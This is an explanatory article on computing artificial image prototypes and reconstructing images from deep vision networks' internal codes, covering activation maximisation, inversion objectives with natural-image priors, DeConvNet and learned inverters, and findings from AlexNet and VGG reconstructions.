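# Artificial image prototypes for deep networks and their relation to image reconstruction

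## What is an artificial image prototype?

An artificial image prototype is a picture computed to show what a deep neural network responds to, or what information about an image the network's internal numbers preserve. Researchers use these pictures to study image classifiers and other vision models, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly. The phrase comes from a survey of methods for explaining black-box models. The techniques are older than the phrase and are also called network inversion, activation maximisation and feature visualisation.

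In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi examined a close copy of the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had published in 2012. They passed an image through the classifier and kept only the 1,000 numbers that it computes just before its last step. They then rebuilt the image from those numbers, starting from random noise, and got five different results by changing the noise. The classifier computes nearly the same 1,000 numbers for all five, which makes them "practically equivalent" for the model, in the paper's words. The 1,000 numbers do not determine the details that differ among the five images.

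### Layers, units and gradients

A computer stores a colour image as an array of pixel values, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for every position. The classifier in the Oxford experiment takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. A network is a function that turns this array into other numbers, layer by layer. Each neuron performs a simple computation on the outputs of the previous layer, typically a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). Training means finding good values for the weights.

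The early layers of an image classifier are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position of the image. The outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel. The first layer of the Oxford network has 96 channels, and each value in them depends on a patch of the image 11 pixels wide. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, and each value depends on a patch 163 pixels wide. The next two layers have 4,096 numbers each and the last has 1,000, and every number in these three layers can depend on the whole image.

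An image's representation, or code, at a given layer is the list of numbers that the network computes for the image at that layer. It is often written Φ(x), where x is the image and Φ is the network up to that layer. A unit is one component of the representation, which can be a single neuron, a channel, or one of the network's 1,000 final outputs. These outputs are class scores, one for each category that the classifier has learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all 1,000 exponentials. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the scores instead of the probabilities, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

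The methods also need the gradient of a unit with respect to the pixels. Suppose that one pixel value increases by a tiny amount while all the others stay the same. The unit's response changes by some amount too, and the ratio of the two changes is the derivative for that pixel value. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives, 154,587 of them in the Oxford network, and the algorithm called back-propagation computes them all in a single backward pass through the layers. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the unit's response. Repeating the step gives a search:

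x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here a(x) is the unit's response to image x, and ε is a small step size.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that the search for a prototype uses nearly the same procedure as training. Each training step changes the network's weights, but not the images, to reduce the classifier's errors. The search takes place after training, and each step changes the image while the weights stay fixed.

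For a unit in the first layer, one can work out the result by hand. Before the nonlinear step, the unit's response is a weighted sum of pixel values, w · x, plus a constant. The gradient is therefore w for every image, and each step adds another multiple of w, so the response grows without limit. To prevent this, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, held the overall magnitude of the image fixed. The best image is then proportional to w, so it is a picture of the unit's filter. No such formula exists for deeper units. Their gradient changes as the image changes, and the search may stop at an image that is better than similar images but not the best overall.

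### Selected and computed prototypes

Many papers use the word "prototype" for a real item that an algorithm picks from a dataset. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes two such algorithms. MMD-CRITIC selects the items that best match the distribution of the whole dataset, and adds "criticisms" from the regions that those items represent poorly. ProtoDash is a variant that also weights each selected item. MMD-CRITIC needs only the data, not a trained model. Other selection methods run a network on a collection of photographs and keep those that most strongly activate a chosen unit.

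A computed prototype need not resemble any item in the dataset. Montavon and colleagues use the word in this sense, for an input that is readable to a person and representative of what an output neuron has learned. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) uses it the same way, and gives the example of a "typical" image of the digit 5 calculated from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The paper discusses selecting real items separately, as an example-based approach.

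Selecting a prototype from a collection of photographs is simpler than computing one, and it guarantees a realistic picture. But a photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch causes the response. The collection may also lack the most informative images, and the nine strongest examples, a customary number to inspect, may show only one of several things the unit responds to. A computed image can in principle separate the features that cause a response from those that merely accompany them. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and colleagues make this their main argument for computing images. They also acknowledge that a dataset has the advantage of including examples that activate the unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly, whereas computing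 an image generally produces one extreme case.

Real images that best match a concept and images computed from noise can agree. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) compared the two on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. They trained a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to recognise the concept "car". Among 100 test images of the concept, those that best matched this detector were broad street scenes with roads, vegetation and buildings. Images computed from noise also contained road and vegetation. When they trained a second detector with outlines of where the cars were, the best real matches shifted to shiny car parts, and roads became less prominent in the computed images. Both methods showed the first detector's reliance on background, which is some evidence that the computed images reflected a property of the detector, though the comparison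 rests on visual inspection.

Neither approach has displaced the other. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) still describe a trade-off: a finite dataset may contain only weak or unstable examples of what activates a feature, while optimisation can produce images that activate it strongly but are unlike any natural image.

### Two questions that a computed image can answer

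One use of the search is to find out what a code retains of an image. This procedure, called inversion or reconstruction, searches for an image whose code matches that of a reference image. If several matching images differ in some respect, the code does not record that difference. The five Oxford pictures are reconstructions of this kind.

An artificial prototype can also show what a prediction, or any single unit, responds to. Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes the chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, with no reference image to match. The result represents the unit or class as a whole. A reconstruction is typical only of the images that share its code, so reconstructing an image of one dog does not show what the "dog" score responds to in general.

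Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, treat image reconstruction and prototype generation as searches for a pre-image, meaning any image whose representation has a required property. In reconstruction the representation must match a given code, while a prototype must produce a high value in one component. Both tasks use the same optimisation with a different term in the objective. The paper adds a third task, caricaturisation, which starts from an existing image and exaggerates whatever the network already detects in it.

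Artificial image prototypes differ from a heatmap, which marks the pixels in one photograph that supported one decision. Montavon and colleagues reserve "explanation" for identifying such pixels, and use "interpretation" for turning an abstract learned concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at.

### Why the search needs a prior

Without added constraints on the image, the search usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the 2012 classifier. They start from a random image and follow the gradient until the output is high. The network then classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency patterns. According to Olah and colleagues, carefully tuning the step size does not solve the problem. Inversion has the same problem. When Mahendran and Vedaldi considerably weakened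 their preference for smooth images, the results still matched the deep codes very accurately but barely resembled natural images.

A code of 1,000 numbers places only 1,000 conditions on an image's 154,587 pixel values. To a first approximation, the pixel values of any image can therefore vary in at least 153,587 independent directions without changing the code. Most arrays of pixel values look like static, so an unguided search is unlikely to find one that looks like a photograph.

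Training does not close this gap, because a classifier learns only from natural images and its behaviour on anything else is, as Mahendran and Vedaldi put it, essentially "unspecified". This also allows adversarial examples, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes a network label a school bus as an ostrich. Olah and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is another cause. Some layers sample their input at intervals, and back-propagation through them leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search then copies into the image. They add that nobody fully understands why these patterns form.

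The remedy is a natural-image prior, an assumption about what natural images look like that becomes part of the search. Montavon and colleagues give the idea a probabilistic form. Let p(c|x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to class c for image x, and let p(x) be the probability of meeting x among natural images. The search then maximises

log p(c|x) + log p(x)

If both models are accurate, this sum equals log p(x|c) plus a constant, by Bayes' rule. The prototype is then the most probable image given the class. Maximizing the first term alone would instead yield the image the classifier is most certain about.

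Nobody has an exact formula for p(x), so every method uses a substitute. A generic prior consists of simple rules or statistics, and may penalise extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels. A learned prior comes from a model trained on images. If the prior is too weak, the search produces images very different from those the network will process in use. If it is too strong, the search mostly maximises the prior itself, and the result can look convincing while hiding a fault in the classifier. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the prior's strength according to its purpose. For checking a model for faults, the priority is to avoid an overly strong prior, and a mild preference for natural colours may be enough. An overly weak prior is the greater concern for someone who already trusts the model's predictions and wants to learn about the class.

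### A short history

The basic technique is almost as old as training networks by back-propagation. In 1986 Ronald Williams, in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, kept a network's weights fixed and adjusted its inputs until it produced a specified output. He demonstrated this on a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that converted text to speech. The aim was to recover the spelling of words from their sounds. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for continuous networks in general and noted that the resulting input is not unique and depends on the starting point. The Oxford group later used this property to obtain several reconstructions from one code.

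Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, using networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural-image patches of 12 by 12. To their surprise, most of the nine random starts they tried led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Because the network had been trained with labels, they knew which class each output stood for and could compute an "artificial image" for each class. Their only prior was a penalty on the overall magnitude of the pixel values. Mahendran and Vedaldi returned to inversion in 2015, applied it to every layer of a modern classifier, and added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Their 2016 paper brought inversion and activation maximisation into one framework.

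*SALVE* (2025) still uses this recipe. It starts from random noise, maximises a chosen response, and penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. The target, however, is now a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhou and colleagues also study such features in the recent vision model DINOv3.

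## How is an image rebuilt from a network's internal code?

To invert a code, Mahendran and Vedaldi first run the network on a reference image x₀, such as a photograph of a flamingo, and store its code Φ₀ = Φ(x₀) at the layer they want to study. They then start from an image of random values and use the gradient to change it in a few hundred small steps. The search reduces the sum of the distance between the new image's code and Φ₀ and a penalty for images that look unnatural.

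The search starts from noise, so any detail in the result that is specific to the flamingo photograph must have come from the code. The penalty contributes general properties, such as smoothness, which are the same for every reference image.

The method works for any representation whose derivatives can be computed. Mahendran and Vedaldi also applied it to HOG and dense SIFT, two hand-designed descriptors that summarise the directions of edges in small cells of an image. To get the derivatives, they rewrote both descriptors as equivalent convolutional networks. The target code can also come from sources other than a photograph. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a paper on using brain activity to decode what people see, uses the same kind of pixel search with targets that a model predicted from EEG recordings.

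### The objective

In the 2016 version of the method, the search looks for the image x that minimises

E(x) = C · ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R_α(x) + R_TV(x)

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared components. The fraction is the loss, which measures how far the code of the candidate image is from the target code. R_α penalises extreme pixel values and R_TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels; together they form the natural-image prior. C weights the loss relative to these two penalties.

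Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts the loss on a common scale across layers, whose values may differ greatly in size. The loss is 0 if the codes match exactly and 1 if the candidate's code is all zeros. Mahendran and Vedaldi also scale the penalties so that each is around 1 for a reasonable image. They report that this makes a very significant difference, because otherwise they would have to tune the settings carefully for every type of representation. To rebuild an image from part of a code, they set the unwanted components to zero in both the numerator and the denominator.

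Adding a penalty to a measure of mismatch is a standard approach to problems in which many answers fit the data. *Image reconstruction with the JWST Interferometer* (Charles, Desdoigts and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective of this form to reconstruct images of Jupiter's moon Io and other targets from James Webb Space Telescope measurements. Its mismatch term compares a simulated measurement with the real one, whereas inversion compares two codes.

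### Two penalties on unnatural images

The first penalty keeps pixel values within a normal range:

R_α(x) = (1 / HW) · Σ ( ‖x(v,u)‖ / B )^α

H and W are the height and width of the image in pixels, and the sum runs over all rows v and columns u. The vector x(v,u) contains the red, green and blue values of one pixel with an average subtracted, so a vector of zeros represents an average colour, not black. B is the typical length of this vector. Mahendran and Vedaldi set B to 80 and the exponent α to 6. With these values, the penalty hardly affects ordinary pixels but rises steeply for extreme ones. A vector of length B adds 1 to the sum, a vector half that long adds 1/64, and a vector 1.5 times that long adds about 11.

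The loss alone often cannot keep pixel values in range, because some networks have layers that normalise their input, so multiplying the whole image by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The 2016 version uses both a gradual penalty and a hard limit of 2B on the length of each pixel vector, because with the limit alone many pixels ended up at the extremes. The 2015 version used a simpler formula that raised each colour value to the sixth power separately, which could slightly bias the colours.

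The second penalty concerns neighbouring pixels:

R_TV(x) = (1 / HW) · Σ ( g(v,u,k) / V )^β

g(v,u,k) = √( [x(v,u+1,k) − x(v,u,k)]² + [x(v+1,u,k) − x(v,u,k)]² )

For each pixel and each colour channel k, g combines the pixel's differences from its neighbours to the right and below. V is a typical value of g, and Mahendran and Vedaldi set V to B/6.5, or about 12. The penalty is zero for an image of one uniform colour and very high for noise, in which almost every pixel differs sharply from the next.

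### Spikes and blur

With β = 1, the second penalty is ordinary total variation, a common tool in image restoration. It allows abrupt changes between flat regions, so it preserves edges. Charles and colleagues note that too much of it makes an image look cartoonish. With β = 2, the penalty is quadratic and smooths the whole image. Mahendran and Vedaldi called both versions total variation in 2015 and corrected the name in a footnote a year later.

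The first reconstructions, made with β = 1, contained isolated bright or dark spikes. The spikes appear because the early layers sample the image at intervals, so the code constrains the picture more tightly at some points than at others. If the code requires a certain brightness at one point and the surroundings have a different brightness, the picture must change between them somewhere, and the exponent β determines where that change is penalized least.

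A rise of 10 units along a row of pixels can happen in one jump or in ten steps of 1 unit. The penalty for each, with V set to 1 for simplicity, is as follows.

| Exponent β | One jump of 10 | Ten steps of 1 | Effect in reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | Worse spikes |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Spikes |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 10 | No spikes, some blur |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | No spikes, some blur |

At β = 1, a sudden jump and a gradual change of the same total size have the same penalty along a row. In two dimensions, the penalty favours the sudden jump. A round spot of radius r that differs from its surroundings by h has a penalty of about 2πr · h, the length of its boundary times the size of the jump. This penalty falls as the spot shrinks, so matching the code at one point with the smallest penalty means changing as small an area as possible, which produces a spike. At β = 2, one large jump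 has a much higher penalty than many small ones, so the search spreads the change over the surrounding region.

Mahendran and Vedaldi recognised the spikes from work on filling in missing parts of images. They point to an example in Chen, Ranftl and Pock (2014), *A bi-level view of inpainting*, in which several methods restore a photograph from a random 10% of its pixels. Chen and colleagues also note that the quadratic penalty smooths edges too much. But in their compression tests, which kept about 5% of the pixels at carefully chosen positions, a version of total variation did not improve on the quadratic penalty.

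Exponents below 1 match the statistics of photographs better, because most neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar and a few differ sharply. But they also make the spikes worse, so Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 and accepted some blur. A soft outline in one of their reconstructions may come from this choice, so it does not show that the code has lost the position of the edge.

### The search through pixel space

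Each iteration needs the gradient of E with respect to the pixels. Back-propagation through the network gives the part that comes from the loss, and the two penalties have simple derivatives of their own. The 2015 version then updates the image by gradient descent with momentum:

μ ← 0.9 μ − η ∇E(x)

x ← x + μ

Here ∇E(x) is the gradient, η is the step size, and μ is a running combination of recent gradients. A gradient from ten iterations earlier keeps about 35% of its original weight. Changes in a consistent direction accumulate, while changes that alternate in sign largely cancel. Mahendran and Vedaldi run the search for a few hundred iterations with a fixed step size, then reduce it tenfold until the image settles.

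The 2016 version uses an algorithm called AdaGrad to adapt the step size for each pixel value separately. If a pixel value has recently had large gradients, its steps become smaller. After each step, any value outside the permitted range is moved back to the limit. The main search takes 300 iterations and jitters the image, shifting it randomly by a few pixels before each pass through the network. A further 50 iterations without jitter, at a tenth of the step size, slightly improve the match. On an ordinary processor, the whole search takes from a few seconds for a shallow layer to a few minutes for a deep one. A graphics processor is at least ten times faster.

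The search may end in a local minimum, an image better than similar ones but not the best overall. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that gradient descent is still a reasonable choice because it also works for training such networks, which is arguably the harder problem.

### How the weights change with depth

Mahendran and Vedaldi adjust only one setting from layer to layer, the weight C of the loss relative to the penalties. For AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, they set C to 300 up to the third convolutional layer, 100 for the fourth, 20 for the fifth, and 1 for the final pooling layer and the fully connected layers. In VGG-16, a deeper classifier, C stays at 300 through the first ten convolutional layers and reaches 1 only after the thirteenth. In the 2015 version, they fixed the weight of the loss and instead raised the weight of the neighbour penalty, from 0.5 in the early layers to 5 in the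 middle and 50 in the deepest.

With C = 300, a remaining distance of only 6% of the target code's length adds about 1 to the objective, as much as either penalty adds for a typical image, so the search must match the code closely. With C = 1, even a code of zeros would add no more than 1, so the search can accept a less accurate match to get a smoother picture.

The strength of the penalty changes because early codes determine the fine detail of an image, and a strong penalty would remove it. Deep codes leave much more undetermined, so a strong penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, and without one the result is hard to read. Mahendran and Vedaldi could have chosen the weights by an automatic test of reconstruction error, but they judged partly by eye because they wanted visually meaningful pictures. Charles and colleagues describe a more formal procedure, in which one plots the mismatch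 against the penalty for many weights and picks the weight at the bend of the L-shaped curve. They add that visual inspection is almost always sufficient.

When images are reconstructed from successive layers of a deep network, both the code and the strength of the prior change from layer to layer, so the increasing smoothness of the images does not by itself measure lost information.

### Many images for one code

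Many images match a deep code, partly because a useful classifier should give the same label to a bird in sunlight and in shade. Its deeper codes therefore change little with lighting, and images that differ only in lighting are equally good solutions. The search also adds variation, since different random starts can lead to different local minima.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare several reconstructions that match the same code to find out what the code leaves out, which a single reconstruction could not show. For example, if the bird's legs are in a different position in each reconstruction, the code does not record their exact position.

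Both papers measure success by comparing codes rather than pixels, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would count changes such as moved legs as errors, although the experiment is meant to reveal them. The 2016 paper divides the distance between the codes of the reconstruction and the original by the length of the original's code. It also checks whether the network assigns both images to the same class. The 2015 paper instead divides the distance by the average distance between the codes of 100 test photographs. This shows whether a distance is large or small, since 0.1 would be a serious error if the codes of different photographs were almost identical.

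Differences between reconstructions could also mean that some searches had failed. To test this, Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the inversion from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs and compared the final errors. The errors were nearly the same from start to start, except with C = 1, the setting they use for the deepest layers, so the evidence is weaker there. For those layers they rely on the reconstructions' class labels, which mostly match those of the original photographs. Reconstructions with matching labels are equivalent for classification, though their codes may differ.

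Agreement among reconstructions is also weaker evidence than disagreement. If every result has a smooth background, the code may require one, or the penalty may have produced it each time. Shu (2026) states in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that a class of images matches a given code, and that the starting point, penalties and path of the search select one of them. In Shu's demonstration, searches from three random starts matched the target about equally well, but none of the results corresponded closely to the source image.

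Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on the purpose. Charles and colleagues want to know what Io really looks like, so they use the penalty to rule out physically implausible pictures. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, want to recover usable images when a device transmits features instead of photographs. They accept that their system must generate plausible details that the features do not determine. A second network can also be trained to convert codes directly into images. This network is much faster than a search, but Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that it may return an average of the possible images, which would hide the differences they want to study.

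### The contrast with DeConvNet

DeConvNet (deconvolutional network) also turns a network's activity back into a picture, but it uses more than the code. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) first run a photograph through the classifier. They then choose one activation, set all the others in that layer to zero, and send the result back through the layers.

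The main difficulty is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region and discards its position. Zeiler and Fergus record the lost positions during the forward pass and call them "switches". Their method, DeConvNet, then works backward, putting each value at its recorded position and leaving the rest of the region empty. It then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. Repeating these operations for every layer leads back to the pixels.

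The method can show which part of a photograph activated a channel. In one case, the photographs that most strongly activated a channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the DeConvNet pictures showed that the channel responded to grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of several photographs with a grey square. The channel's activity fell sharply when the square hid the structure that DeConvNet had displayed, so the pictures had identified relevant regions.

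Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeConvNet is almost the same calculation as one pass of back-propagation. The two differ only where the network replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron received −1 in the forward pass and so output 0, back-propagation stops the returning signal there, because a tiny change in the neuron's input would not change its output. DeConvNet instead lets the returning signal through only if that signal is positive. Inversion computes hundreds of true gradients on an image that began as noise, whereas DeConvNet makes a single backward pass based on a real photograph.

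The switches come from that photograph, so they carry information about where its edges and shapes are. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe DeConvNet as "copying rather than inferring" this geometry. Inversion must infer the positions from the code, and if the code does not contain them, they vary between reconstructions. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) likewise point out in *Striving for Simplicity* that a DeConvNet picture made with switches depends on a particular image and does not directly show what the network has learned.

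This extra information can determine most of the resulting picture. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the recorded information from one photograph of a house and changed the neuron that DeConvNet was supposed to visualise. They tried the most active neuron, another chosen at random, and a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures hardly changed, especially for deep layers.

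Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found the same with a photograph of a tabby cat and the classifier VGG-16. The DeConvNet picture stayed almost the same whichever class score they started from. They also explain how a sharp, recognisable picture can arise in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Max pooling tends to select filters that respond positively to the image patch they cover. Each random filter looks like noise, but those that respond positively all resemble the patch slightly. When DeConvNet adds many of them, the noise averages out and an approximate copy of the patch remains. Their proof covers random weights, and for trained networks the evidence comes from experiments like the one with the cat.

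According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, searches that start from noise avoid this problem because the initial image contains no switch positions from a chosen photograph, and the network computes new positions at every iteration as the image changes.

Shu's recent method deliberately uses the source photograph. It sends a selected feature backwards through the network in a single pass, using derivatives computed at that photograph and a statistical correction at each stage. Shu aims to show what the feature picks out in the photograph, and does not judge success by resemblance to the original. Control tests confirmed that the resulting picture depends on both the feature and the photograph. A feature of all zeros gave an empty picture, and substituting the forward pass of another photograph changed the result accordingly.

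## What have rebuilt images shown about networks?

In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt the first 100 images of ImageNet's 2012 validation set from every layer of AlexNet, which had not been trained on them. A year later they repeated the experiment with a revised method and added reconstructions from two other classifiers, VGG-M and the deeper VGG-16. Later work has confirmed much of what they found, but has also shown that the codes in the deepest layers contain more information than their reconstructions showed.

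### How closely the codes match

A rebuilt image is evidence about a code only if the network computes nearly the same code for it. In their 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi report errors as percentages of the average distance between the codes of two photographs. An error of 100% means that the rebuilt image's code is as far from the target code as an unrelated photograph's code typically is.

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested their search on HOG, a hand-designed edge descriptor. The closest existing tool was HOGgle, which Vondrick and colleagues had trained to turn HOG descriptors into pictures. The search had an average error of 28%, against 66% for HOGgle, but it took a minute per image rather than two or three seconds. Vondrick and colleagues had also tried a direct search and found it no better than HOGgle, so Mahendran and Vedaldi credit their improvement to the choice of penalty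 and to having exact derivatives. The 2016 paper instead measures error relative to the size of the target code, which narrows the gap to 37% for the search against 60% for HOGgle.

HOG assigns each edge to the nearest of 18 directions. When Mahendran and Vedaldi divided each edge between two neighbouring directions instead, the error fell from 28% to 11%. Dense SIFT, the other descriptor, also had an error of 11% but gave much more detailed pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to HOG's heavier normalisation, which discards more of the image. So two codes can have the same error but preserve very different amounts of detail, because the error measures only how well the search matched the code.

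AlexNet was not considerably harder to invert than either descriptor, although it is much larger and deeper. The table gives the average error for six of AlexNet's 20 processing steps at three strengths of the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Each strength is ten times the one before, and bold marks the one that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for each step.

| Step in AlexNet | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
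|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| First pooling | **21.9%** | 30.3% | 54.1% |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4% | 14.2% | **18.6%** |
| Last layer (class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

With the chosen strengths, the error was below 20% at 16 of the 20 steps and highest at the fifth convolution, at 25.7%. The last layer had the lowest error, 8.5%, even under the strong penalty. Very many images can match that layer's 1,000 numbers, so its low error does not mean that it preserves the image best.

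In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. The standard deviation of the error across starts was about 0.02 or less, except at the setting for the deepest layers. With a suitable penalty for each layer, AlexNet assigned more than 80% of the rebuilt images to the same class as the original in most cases. AlexNet has 1,000 classes to assign, so chance cannot explain this agreement. Even in those cases, up to one in five reconstructions may have changed class, which is a reason not to draw conclusions from a single picture.

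### From photographs to scrambled parts

Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt a photograph of a red fox from each layer of the three classifiers. Reconstructions from the first few layers matched the photograph almost exactly. Those from the later convolutional layers still showed this particular fox but became steadily fuzzier. The fully connected layers, whose 4,096 numbers no longer form a grid of positions, instead produced an arrangement of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. Even the 1,000 class scores, which in principle only need to indicate a category, preserved some details of the photograph.

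Repeated reconstructions of a spoonbill photograph from one of VGG-16's last convolutional layers differed slightly in the position of the bird's legs. Reconstructions from the network's second fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and at different sizes. Reconstructions of a flamingo from AlexNet's deepest layers showed the same kind of repetition.

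An abstract painting gave a similar result. The reconstructions had much the same texture but differed in the number and direction of the edges, the positions of the corners and the colours of the patches. The deep codes had recorded the kind of pattern without its layout. ImageNet has no class for such patterns, so the network had never learned to classify them, yet the codes still captured their distinctive features. This suggests that the codes are fairly general.

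Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers treat the original photograph and several scrambled versions of it as equivalent. This is evidently good enough for classification, but they also describe it as a weakness, because a jumble of parts that no person would mistake for a bird can receive the code of a bird.

The three networks differ in how quickly detail disappears. VGG-M gave sharper pictures than AlexNet, as expected from its denser filters. Detail faded more gradually in VGG-16, whose late convolutional layers preserved the fox's nose and eyes better than the corresponding layer of VGG-M. Pictures from VGG-16's deep layers were also often magnified. A monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of the abstract painting were about 70% larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that VGG-16 favours large objects because it represents fine texture better.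 These comparisons were made by eye on a few test images.

Many of the deep reconstructions also contain large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the networks cause this, because the penalties used in the reconstruction treat the three colour channels alike and the green remained when they weakened the penalty on neighbouring pixels. They also found green areas in reconstructions of ten further images that had no green patches, and in reconstructions from a network trained to recognise places.

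### Reconstructing from part of a code

The search can also match only some components of a code, which shows what those components contribute. Mahendran and Vedaldi matched only a central window of 5 by 5 positions in each convolutional layer. The penalties then leave blank any part of the image that does not affect the window.

The network's architecture limits how much of the image can affect a value, or a group of values, in a layer. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, each value depends on a patch 99 pixels wide, and the patches for neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart, so five values in a row can depend on a patch 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels wide. In the fifth convolutional layer, the same calculation gives 227 pixels, the full width of the image. For some layers, the reconstructed area was much smaller than this limit. A unit's theoretical field of view can therefore overstate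 how much of the image noticeably influences it.

AlexNet's channels form two groups that do not exchange information in the first several layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt images from each group separately. One group gave images dominated by colour, and the other gave sharper edges and differences in brightness. This difference arose during training, without anyone designing it.

### Training a second network to invert the first

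Dosovitskiy and Brox, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016), replaced the search with a second network. They ran AlexNet on ImageNet's training images, stored the codes, and trained the second network, f, to predict each image x from its code φ by minimising the squared error over all pixels, ‖x − f(φ)‖². They trained a separate network for each layer. Training is slow, but each reconstruction then takes one pass of about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with a reported 6 seconds for the search. The method does not need the gradient of the representation, so it also works for descriptors that have none.

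An inverter of this kind returns an average. Suppose that a certain pixel is black (0) in half of the images that share a code and white (255) in the other half. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is 127.5, a mid-grey that occurs in none of them. The same holds for every pixel, so the ideal inverter computes

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

which is the mean of all natural images with code φ₀, weighted by how probable they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox use this property to interpret the pictures. Sharp areas show what one can confidently infer from the code, and blur shows what the code leaves open.

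The average image may not itself have the right code. Perera and colleagues recently tested an inverter on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier. The inverter can run in a single step, which in theory gives roughly the average, or in 20 steps, which generate one specific image. The single-step images were slightly closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but their codes were twice as far from the target, at a cosine distance of 0.105 against 0.052 for the 20-step images. A separate model that outlines objects also did worse on the single-step images, scoring 38% against 66%.

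The learned inverter picks up a prior from its training data rather than using an explicit penalty on unnatural images, and this prior can supply information that the code lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG descriptors computed from greyscale images, which contain no colour. Their inverter still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees, often correctly, though it left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. When they fed their AlexNet inverters random codes that did not come from any image, the codes for the fully connected layers gave fairly realistic pictures, so a realistic appearance is not evidence that the details came from the code.

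Which of the two approaches appears more accurate also depends on how error is measured. Dosovitskiy and Brox measure it in pixels, as a fraction of the average distance between two test images. On HOG, their inverter had an error of 0.24, compared with 0.61 for HOGgle and 0.63 for the search. The search did no better than HOGgle by this measure, although the codes of its images matched the target far more closely. Each method does best on the quantity it minimises. Pixel error is the more suitable measure when the goal is to recover the original photograph, while code error is better for studying which images the network treats as equivalent.

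### Do deep codes retain colour and position?

The two methods lead to different conclusions about AlexNet's deep layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that reconstructions by search lost colour and position completely. Their own reconstructions from the same layers were blurry but had the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right places. The pixel error about doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but remained fairly low even in reconstructions from the class scores.

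The colours in images rebuilt from class scores seem to come from the scores themselves, whereas for HOG the inverter's prior supplied them. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple, computed AlexNet's class scores for all three, and inverted the scores. Each rebuilt image had the correct colour. AlexNet had classified the apples as a pomegranate, a Granny Smith apple and a croquet ball, so the inverter could still have derived the colour from the most likely class. To test this, they set the five highest scores to zero and inverted the remaining 995. The pictures changed little, while keeping only the five highest scores damaged them much more. Most of the information about the image was therefore in the small differences among the scores of the other 995 classes.

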